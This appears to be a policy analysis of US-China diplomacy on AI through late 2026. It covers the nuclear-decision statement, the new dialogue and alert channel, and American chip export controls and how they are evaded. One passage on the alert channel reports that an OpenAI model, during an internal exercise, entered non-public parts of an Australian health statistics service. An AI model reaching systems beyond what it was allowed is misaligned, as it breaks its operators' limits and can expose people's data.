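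China did change its diplomatic behaviour. In November it endorsed a narrower version of a position it had declined to endorse in September, which somewhat weakened its solidarity with Russia. When Asia Society reviewed the record in mid-2026, the November statement was the only concrete understanding on AI it could find between the two governments. Sandia National Laboratories also ranks the statement as the most significant outcome of a modest series, but describes it as a promise not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which is more than the presidents said.

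### What the Lima statement leaves open

Before a leader decides whether to launch, satellites and radars detect something, software classifies it, analysts judge whether it is an attack, and planners prepare options. The leader may have only minutes to choose. Shanahan lists five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing its execution. The Lima sentence applies to making the decision. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them.

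Either government could therefore use AI for early warning, for choosing targets or for recommending a response, and still say truthfully that a human makes the decision. Shanahan worries that the human might be relying on false information. People who are short of time tend to trust machines too readily, and they may not know that AI has shaped a report from an ordinary intelligence unit. Saalman describes China's growing early-warning network of long-range radars and satellites, and expects AI to help the country's missile forces sift the data.

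Using AI in these systems could also make a war less likely. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report which argued that better reconnaissance gives more credible information to leaders who distrust each other. Both countries would benefit from warning systems that make fewer mistakes. Any agreement on early warning would need to separate uses that reduce errors from uses that hide them, and the sentence from Lima does not make that distinction.

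Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think that promises of human control can even create a false sense of security, and note that there is no simple way to verify them. They would rather the two governments agree on a maximum acceptable chance of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers would estimate the risk the way regulators assess nuclear power stations, multiplying the frequency of a possible error by the chance that each successive safeguard fails.

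Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an AI warning system falsely reports a missile once a year. Backup systems fail to correct the error one time in 1,000, human operators miss it one time in 100, and leaders who receive the false warning order a launch one time in 100. The annual risk of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10 million, exactly the proposed limit. If the operators come to trust the system and miss half the false warnings that reach them, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000, even though a human still makes the decision.

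Saltini and Pan acknowledge that it may be impossible to estimate such probabilities with confidence for systems that governments keep secret and have never used in a nuclear war. Each government would also have to trust the other's calculations. But the method shows why a promise about the last step is such a poor guide to the overall danger.

Another gap concerns weapons that can carry either a nuclear or conventional warhead, such as China's CJ-10 cruise missile. Saalman points out that the United States insists on "human control" for nuclear decisions but only on "human judgement" for conventional weapons. A commander who sees such a missile approaching cannot tell which standard governed its launch.

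### What both countries signed

The two governments also met in larger gatherings, where they could support a text without appearing to make a concession to each other.

| Text | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Responsible military AI | Endorsed | Accounts conflict |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Risks of frontier models | Signed | Signed |
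| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Responsible military use | Author | Did not join |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Safe AI for sustainable development | Lead sponsor | Co-sponsored |
| UN General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Helping developing countries build AI capacity | Co-sponsored | Lead sponsor |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Responsible military AI | Endorsed | Declined |
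| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed |

Saalman lists China among the countries that did not endorse the Hague text, but news reports at the time listed it as a supporter. The difference matters a little because, if China did endorse the text, its refusal in Seoul the following year was a step back.

The two UN resolutions are the clearest case of give and take, because each government co-sponsored the other's. Both governments mentioned this in their accounts of the Lima meeting. An American official told Breaking Defense that Washington had negotiated hard with China at the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted the March resolution by consensus. China could have let that resolution pass without adding its name, so its co-sponsorship was a deliberate gesture, which Washington returned in July. Neither government gave up much,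 since General Assembly resolutions are not binding and neither of these covers military AI.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described the dangers of AI, at a safety summit that Britain hosted two weeks before Woodside. Their agreement on the dangers may have made it easier for the presidents to promise talks. But the declaration required no particular action, and it is hard to point to a Chinese or American rule that exists because of it.

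By May 2024, 53 countries had joined the American declaration on military AI. China had not, even though the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan notes that an earlier draft called for human control over them. China has little to gain by endorsing a code of conduct that its main rival wrote, however mild its terms. But in Paris, China signed the text while the new American administration and Britain declined, so refusing to sign is not a purely Chinese habit.

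### Talks outside government

Scholars, former officials and retired officers from the two countries began discussing AI years before their governments did. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began around 2019. Former officials in another series, whose members include Shanahan, began discussing AI around 2018. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum for scientists, started in 2023 and includes prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, its members proposed "red lines" for AI development, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The readouts from Geneva and Lima contain no similar proposals.

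Shanahan's group met in Thailand in the same month as the Geneva talks, and DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes its work in unusual detail. The participants first tried to define an autonomous weapon. They found that they had been talking past each other for some time, partly because the Americans said "system" where the Chinese term was translated as "platform". They drafted a voluntary code of conduct, then discussed standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents. In an uncomfortable exchange about acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a "75% safety level" and, perhaps as a joke, said that a failure would mean one dead American.

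Serving officials rarely have time for this kind of slow work. In his conversation with Hass, Edelman, who has worked in government, says that officials cannot sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question, so they depend on outsiders to narrow the choices.

The strongest claim that unofficial dialogues had influence concerns the Woodside summit. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven deliverables without such dialogues, because officials first had to become comfortable enough with the subject to recommend it to their leaders. The source was anonymous and had an interest in the claim, but it is plausible because the American members met Pentagon officials before they travelled and were due to brief them afterwards. However, the claim is only about influence over the summit's agenda,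 which led to the Geneva talks.

Evidence of the detailed work is harder to find. The Lima readouts contain nothing as specific as a testing standard or a procedure for investigating accidents, and neither government has said that its armed forces adopted the group's drafts.

One of the group's exercises bears on a problem that the governments took up later. The participants imagined that a software fault had caused one country's autonomous weapon to kill a pilot from the other. They called the countries Green-Land and Blue-Land to keep tempers down. They quickly agreed that nobody would believe the explanation. The country responsible could hope to prove an accident only if it had already shown the other how it tested such weapons. A former American official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had expected to discuss broad principles. Governments using the alert channel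 of September 2026 will face the same difficulty.

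## What the talks of 2026 have produced

American and Chinese leaders or officials have discussed AI at three presidential summits in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and at a round of trade consultations in New York. The two governments have agreed to keep talking and to set up an alert channel. They have published no joint text on AI, so the only way to find out what they agreed is to compare their separate announcements, and the boldest claims appear only in the American ones.

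| Meeting | Both governments report | Only the Americans report | Only the Chinese report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models | A shared aim of promoting AI's development as well as its governance |
| New York, 20–21 September | AI as a subject of the talks | The proposal for an alert channel; the exclusion of chip controls | A formal place for the AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
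| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; an alert channel; faster work on military crisis communication | Agreement on the name "super intelligence" | A commitment to hold the next exchange in November, not merely by then |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | AI as a subject of the talks | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in major military actions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control; a planned "action plan" for the wider relationship |

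### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 6 May, a week before Trump's trip to Beijing, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue with Bessent in the lead, a report Fudan University noted at the time. Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of hacking, had made the subject urgent. Government officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt markets, and Bessent expected Google and OpenAI to make similar advances. The administration said Bessent had the role because he already handled China, though a threat to banks is also a natural concern for a Treasury secretary.

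Bessent said Beijing agreed to talks because of the American lead in AI. The timing isn't enough to show whether he was right, because Mythos both endangered Chinese networks and gave further evidence that American models were better, and either could have led Beijing to talk.

During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal. Five days later, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard presented this as confirmation of Bessent's remarks. Guo confirmed the dialogue, but his published remarks do not mention a protocol, and none has appeared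 since.

The first session took another four months to arrange. In July, Reuters reported that the governments planned to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). AI was also on the agenda of a semi-official dialogue in Beijing on 25 August. Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants there, including the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

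The delay frustrated some who wanted talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given how fast the technology was advancing and how many incidents involved frontier systems.

### An AI session inside the trade talks

Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and Li Chenggang on Sunday 20 September at the Manhattan headquarters of JPMorgan. The bank lent them the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown. Lower-ranking officials continued the talks on Monday.

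According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask labs in both countries to share information about threats. The main news to emerge was Bessent's proposal for an alert channel, which he described as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty.

Chinese officials disclosed less. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they covered AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the official account, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Stanciuc points out that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the American proposal, and that the governments had agreed to meet again about AI without setting a date, place or format.

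Four days after the session, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry listed what the consultations had covered, including tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. The spokesperson then mentioned the first AI dialogue but gave no result, according to Global Times. The AI dialogue had been added to an established series of economic and trade consultations, then in its eighth round.

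The public accounts list four senior trade and finance officials and no technical experts, and they don't give the length of the AI discussion. MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted specialists to compare methods for testing models, but there is no public evidence that anyone did so in New York.

### The state visit and its two texts

Trump lowered expectations on the morning of his main meeting with Xi. He wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and "That is China's position also." He did not expect any moves towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, Xi called for safeguards and human control of AI, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported, so Trump's description of the Chinese position was at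 best incomplete.

On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced the dialogue and the alert channel later that evening, and Beijing followed the next day. The two governments issued separate announcements, but the sentences on AI are similar enough to show that officials had negotiated the wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

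The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in the name of the dialogue and the timing of the next exchange, which would take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on "risks and benefits", and both include a channel for incidents. These sentences are the firmest result of the year's diplomacy on AI, because each government published them under its own name. They do not commit either government to changing how it develops, tests or uses the technology.

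The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had recently introduced the new term at the UN General Assembly, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). Beijing's list of outcomes still used "artificial intelligence".

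China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's choice of term and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Two months later, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" in summarising Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" in summarising Xi's. The name itself matters little, but the White House had announced an agreement on it that Beijing has not put into practice. That is a reason to look for Chinese confirmation when an American official announces something more important.

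### Was there a November session?

On 10 November, Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which he said was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He had announced a protocol of best practices in Beijing six months earlier, but he still described this exchange as something to come.

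Bessent's agenda also remained an American one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither testing before release nor human authority over important decisions. By 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a date for a separate AI session.

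There is no public sign that the promised exchange took place. Officials held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it six days later, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. No similar announcement about AI had appeared by early December. Officials may have held an unannounced working-level call, and either government could claim that the presidents' conversation counted as the exchange, since neither text specified who had to attend. The dialogue's only publicly known meeting was in September.

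### What Bessent said about military decisions

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had announced tighter restrictions on China's access to AI chips. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

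- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Taken literally, the first version is so broad that it would cover a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, which navies have used for decades. The last is much narrower. A general could order an attack and let AI choose every target, and a human would still have been involved in launching the operation. The narrower reading is safer because Bessent limited the commitment to "major" actions in two of the three versions. He did not define "major", and being "involved" is a weaker requirement than having control.

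Beijing does not appear to have confirmed any of the three. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's call for human control of AI but nothing on military decisions. Xi may have said more in private, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a specific military commitment.

The omission is more significant because Beijing had confirmed earlier steps within a week. In 2024 it included the sentence on nuclear decisions in its own readout on the day of the Lima meeting. This year it confirmed the dialogue five days after Bessent announced it, and the alert channel six days after he proposed it. Two weeks after he announced the military agreement, Beijing had issued no comparable confirmation.

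The lack of preparation is another reason for caution. Sullivan's team needed more than a year to negotiate one sentence about nuclear weapons. The presidents had an hour in Shenzhen to cover trade, Iran, Taiwan and AI, and nobody has reported earlier work on a military text.

The evidence shows at most that an American participant says the two presidents agreed on a principle. Many readers will have seen the agreement reported as settled fact, as in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), though that article also notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

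McGuire had expected the two governments to accept no such limits on military AI beyond nuclear decisions. If Beijing confirmed Bessent's account, the two governments would also have agreed on a principle for conventional forces, and McGuire's forecast, read strictly, would be wrong.

However, his reasoning that neither government would willingly give up a military advantage would still hold. Neither is known to want software that can start a major operation without orders, so both would give up very little by promising to keep a human involved at that point. Nothing Bessent described clearly extends to requiring human approval for each target a drone attacks. An agreement that did so would test the reasoning, because a military that kept the promise might fight more slowly than one that broke it.

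### Trump's "minimum guardrails"

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on super intelligence, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The article converts its figures into yen and reads like a translation, so its quotations may not preserve Trump's exact words.

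Contrary to the headline, Trump and Xi have not agreed on any guardrails, because they have not discussed what they mean by the term. Xi's published remarks don't include the phrase either. Trump's attitude may have changed slightly, since two months earlier he had wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was.

If so, the change did not extend to regulation. In remarks to the Asia-Pacific summit on the same day, Trump said that he opposed strong rules to control and suppress super intelligence and would not allow them. In September, he had opposed new guardrails on the grounds that the United States might lose its lead. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

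Trump's opposition leaves American negotiators little to offer. They can agree to a telephone line and to sharing notes on how to test models, because neither restricts what American companies may build. They have very little room to accept the UN-led system of global rules that Beijing says it wants, or the Center for American Progress's proposal to discuss slowing development. Chinese negotiators can therefore ask for global rules without much risk that Washington will accept and hold them to the result.

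### What the alert channel still lacks

The alert channel is the most practical product of the talks, but there is no public evidence that it is working yet. In his November speech, Bessent said the two governments were still establishing it. EconoTimes finds that public statements do not specify which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel or what either government should do after a warning. Officials may have settled some of these details in private.

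Bessent has described the threshold in two ways. In September he proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and in November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. An incident that EconoTimes mentions could fit the second description but not the first. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been exposed.

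This was an American model in a foreign government's system, so it might qualify under the November description. Washington would probably say nothing under the September description, because this was hardly a national security event for China. A low threshold would produce many alerts about minor faults, while a high one could leave officials using the channel for the first time in the middle of a crisis.

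Open-weight models make the November description harder to apply. Suppose a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack an American hospital. Neither the company that published the model nor the Chinese government can see what the gang is doing, so the Americans would probably know first. The two governments would then need to use the channel to ask for help as well as to admit to incidents, and neither has publicly described it that way.

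The two governments' different names for the technology could cause trouble here too. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and Beijing announced one for "AI incidents". These are presumably the same channel, but the governments still need to decide whether it covers only incidents involving advanced models or also, for example, a market crash caused by a simple trading program.

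Staffing matters because Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter. A warning sent at three in the afternoon in Washington would arrive at four in the morning in Beijing. Whoever received it would need to understand a technical description of the fault, reach the engineers who could check it and wake someone with the authority to respond. A treasury or a commerce ministry may not have anyone on duty at night who could do this.

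The recipient of a warning could at least acknowledge it, and the sender could promise to identify the system, report whether engineers had stopped it and send regular updates. Without some such understanding, an official who received one message and then nothing for six hours could not tell whether the sender was busy, embarrassed or lying. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond.

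Military accidents may not be fully covered by either this channel or the separate one that the armed forces plan. According to Xinhua, the armed forces are to conclude a memorandum on their channel "as soon as possible". If a Chinese naval drone malfunctioned near an American ship, officers would presumably use the military channel. But if the cause was a civilian AI model that the navy had adapted, the people who understood the fault might be on the other channel. Neither government has explained how the two would work together.

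### Talks run by finance and trade officials

Putting Bessent in charge has made the talks harder to neglect than Biden's channel was. Bessent has influence with the president and regularly meets his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng. The trade consultations will probably continue as long as the two countries dispute tariffs, so an AI dialogue attached to them does not need its own summit to continue.

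The drawback is that AI has to compete with trade for the negotiators' time. Bessent's review of the relationship on 10 November covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of soybeans and coal as well as the AI dialogue, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was fairly easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls, and that both governments might want to start with something easy to show results. The Board of Trade met for the first time in November, but the AI dialogue's second meeting apparently did not take place.

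The arrangement also ties AI safety to the trade relationship. If negotiations over tariffs and rare earths broke down, Beijing could cancel the next consultation, and the AI dialogue would be cancelled too unless the governments had made separate plans. Beijing seems content with the link, since China's commerce ministry has said it will handle follow-up work through the trade mechanism.

Bessent's position is awkward because he is in charge of reducing a danger he ranks second. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). That probably protects him from the charge of being soft on Beijing, and his reputation as a hawk may make it easier to sell a modest agreement in Washington. But it also gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that he would use what he learned about their safety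 problems to keep China behind.

He also announced an agreement on military AI that his department has no power to carry out. The Pentagon decides how American forces use AI, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands Chinese forces. If the presidents did agree on human involvement in major operations, officials in both organisations would have to define the terms and write the orders. Neither government has announced that this work has begun.

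### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is more pressing than AI, because the two governments have not completed the tariff cuts and their truce expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent said after Shenzhen that he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

Neither government has announced an AI agenda for Miami, but the presidents could make modest progress there by naming the offices that will answer the alert channel and setting a date for the dialogue's second session. Xi could also repeat in public the military understanding that Bessent says Xi agreed to in Shenzhen. If Beijing then published that statement in its own readout, as it did after Lima, the understanding would no longer depend on Bessent's account alone.

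## Whether export controls keep China behind

Export controls give Washington leverage over Beijing only if they leave Chinese companies short of computing power and that shortage keeps Chinese models behind American ones. The evidence for a shortage is fairly good. The effect of the shortage on the models is harder to establish, because Chinese chips are years behind American ones but Chinese models are only months behind.

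### Machines, chips and rented time

A Chinese developer can get computing power from chips made in China, imported chips, or chips rented abroad. The American controls initially targeted Chinese chip production and imports.

Controls on chipmaking equipment take effect slowly. A Chinese factory without ASML's best machines can still print advanced circuits with older ones, but it needs more steps and throws away more faulty chips. Controls on high-bandwidth memory add another bottleneck. This memory is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data, and without it an AI chip is idle much of the time.

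The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for finished chips above a set performance limit. Nvidia responded to the first limits by designing slightly weaker chips for China. BIS then rewrote the limits to cover those chips in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls also apply to foreign companies, so Washington can stop TSMC from making a restricted chip for Huawei in Taiwan.

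The Bureau of Industry and Security issued two more rules in the last days of the Biden administration. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chip factories and packagers, to stop restricted companies from ordering AI chips through front companies. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

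| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | Revised limits | Caught chips designed to fall just under the 2022 limits; covered Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines |
| January 2025 | Checks by chip factories | Factories and packagers must look into who is ordering advanced chips |
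| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Planned worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights |
| May 2025 | End of the Diffusion Rule | BIS announced it would not enforce the rule |
| January 2026 | H200 terms | Case-by-case licences for chips up to roughly the H200's level |

Dropping the Diffusion Rule had the side effect of letting companies argue that Chinese-owned firms outside China no longer needed a licence for advanced chips. BIS did not reject that reading until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). Nobody has said publicly how many chips were shipped in the intervening year, and BIS's guidance did not require data centres to stop using them, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported.

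The January 2026 terms deliberately loosened the controls. Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 if the United States received 25 percent of the revenue, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The terms do not cover Nvidia's newer and faster chips, which exceed the limits on processing performance and memory speed listed in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. Sellers must also show that American buyers will still have enough chips, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

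By May, Commerce had approved the sale of some 750,000 H200s to China. That is almost twice China's own output for 2026, which Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026) puts at about 390,000 chips of H200 strength, citing an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But none of the approved chips had been delivered, so the biggest loosening of the controls had not yet added to China's supply.

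### The November rule on remote access

Renting stayed legal for much longer because BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing time was not an export, since no chip or software crossed a border. BIS repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

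The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mostly keeps the old legal principle and puts the condition on the chips instead. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, the operator needs a licence too.

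A significant volume means chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Including the bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just by using shorter, less precise numbers, which allow more operations per second.

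An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. "Aggregate" means that BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips involved, so about 760 H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, reach the 12 million threshold. Since a frontier developer may train a model on tens of thousands of chips, the threshold is low enough to cover any serious training run in a single place.

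An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. The limit also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as one system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be of limited use for training, which requires them to exchange results constantly, but they could work well for serving a finished model to users.

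Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has a weaker legal case here, because the chips are already abroad and the rentals were widely thought to be legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier arrangements contestable. But operators that expect to need Nvidia's next generation of chips still have a strong reason to comply.

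The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore still equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, provided it doesn't rent too much of the capacity to Chinese firms.

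A second exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. BIS says these systems do not pose the same security threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so someone has to check how a Chinese social media company uses the chips as well as who the company is.

BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so it could impose a near-ban or approve so many rentals that little changes, without changing the rule's text.

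The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan they had never seen officials outside BIS write one of its rules. Bessent's Treasury Department, which leads the talks with Beijing, thus helped write a control that Lutnick's Commerce Department has to enforce.

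Shortly before the rule, in the second week of November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed. American officials suspect the Singapore-based company of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice Departments replied that an investigation had begun in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

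The scandal probably sped up the rule rather than prompting it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that officials were already finishing it, and the House had passed a bill on remote access. Huang was back at Nvidia by 4 December, but the rule remains in force.

### What still gets through

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the largest estimate of smuggling, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H200 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. If the estimate is right, smugglers have brought in more than twice as much computing power as China's factories were expected to make in 2026.

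The public part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap is innocent. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped first, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for trade between the two. Many of the servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell.

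The price of the machines is stronger evidence that they contain AI chips. Those passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server but about right for one full of AI chips. Nanos and his colleagues value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from other years, other routes or the firm's private sources, which outsiders can't check. SemiAnalysis also sells its data on chip supply, so it has some interest in the attention a large estimate attracts.

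Epoch AI, a research group, also used trade data and estimated that about $3 billion of chips were smuggled through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That figure covers only one country, so it doesn't contradict the larger one, but the gap between them shows how rough these estimates are. Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of those chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Megaspeed figure may overlap with both estimates.

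Leaks on this scale weaken the controls but don't make them useless. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, one of Nvidia's best chips. Chinese buyers would not pay smugglers a large premium if domestic chips met their needs. A company that pays this premium gets less computing power for its money and is unlikely to get repairs from Nvidia.

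Rental was already getting harder before the November rule, because Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep most of their business non-Chinese. Afterwards, suppliers went further than the rule required. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Dell and Supermicro suspended their shipments too. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These are costs to sellers, mostly in third countries. It won't be clear for some time how much training in China the cutbacks have prevented.

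Export controls still leave a large gap inside the United States. Nanos and his colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre on American soil and use it from China, because no chip leaves the country. They also suspect that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips.

Developers can also get around the controls through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This avoids much of the trial and error of learning to solve problems, and it requires no restricted chips beyond those the developer already has.

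Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a limited group, which kept it from most would-be copiers as well as most hackers. If American companies hold back their strongest systems more often, distillation will become less useful to China at the frontier, whatever happens to the chip rules.

### How far behind the models are

Estimates of the capability gap depend a good deal on the unit. McGuire measures it in months, and his 2026 estimates have stayed between six months and a year. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, compares performance scores. It found that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with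 US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent.

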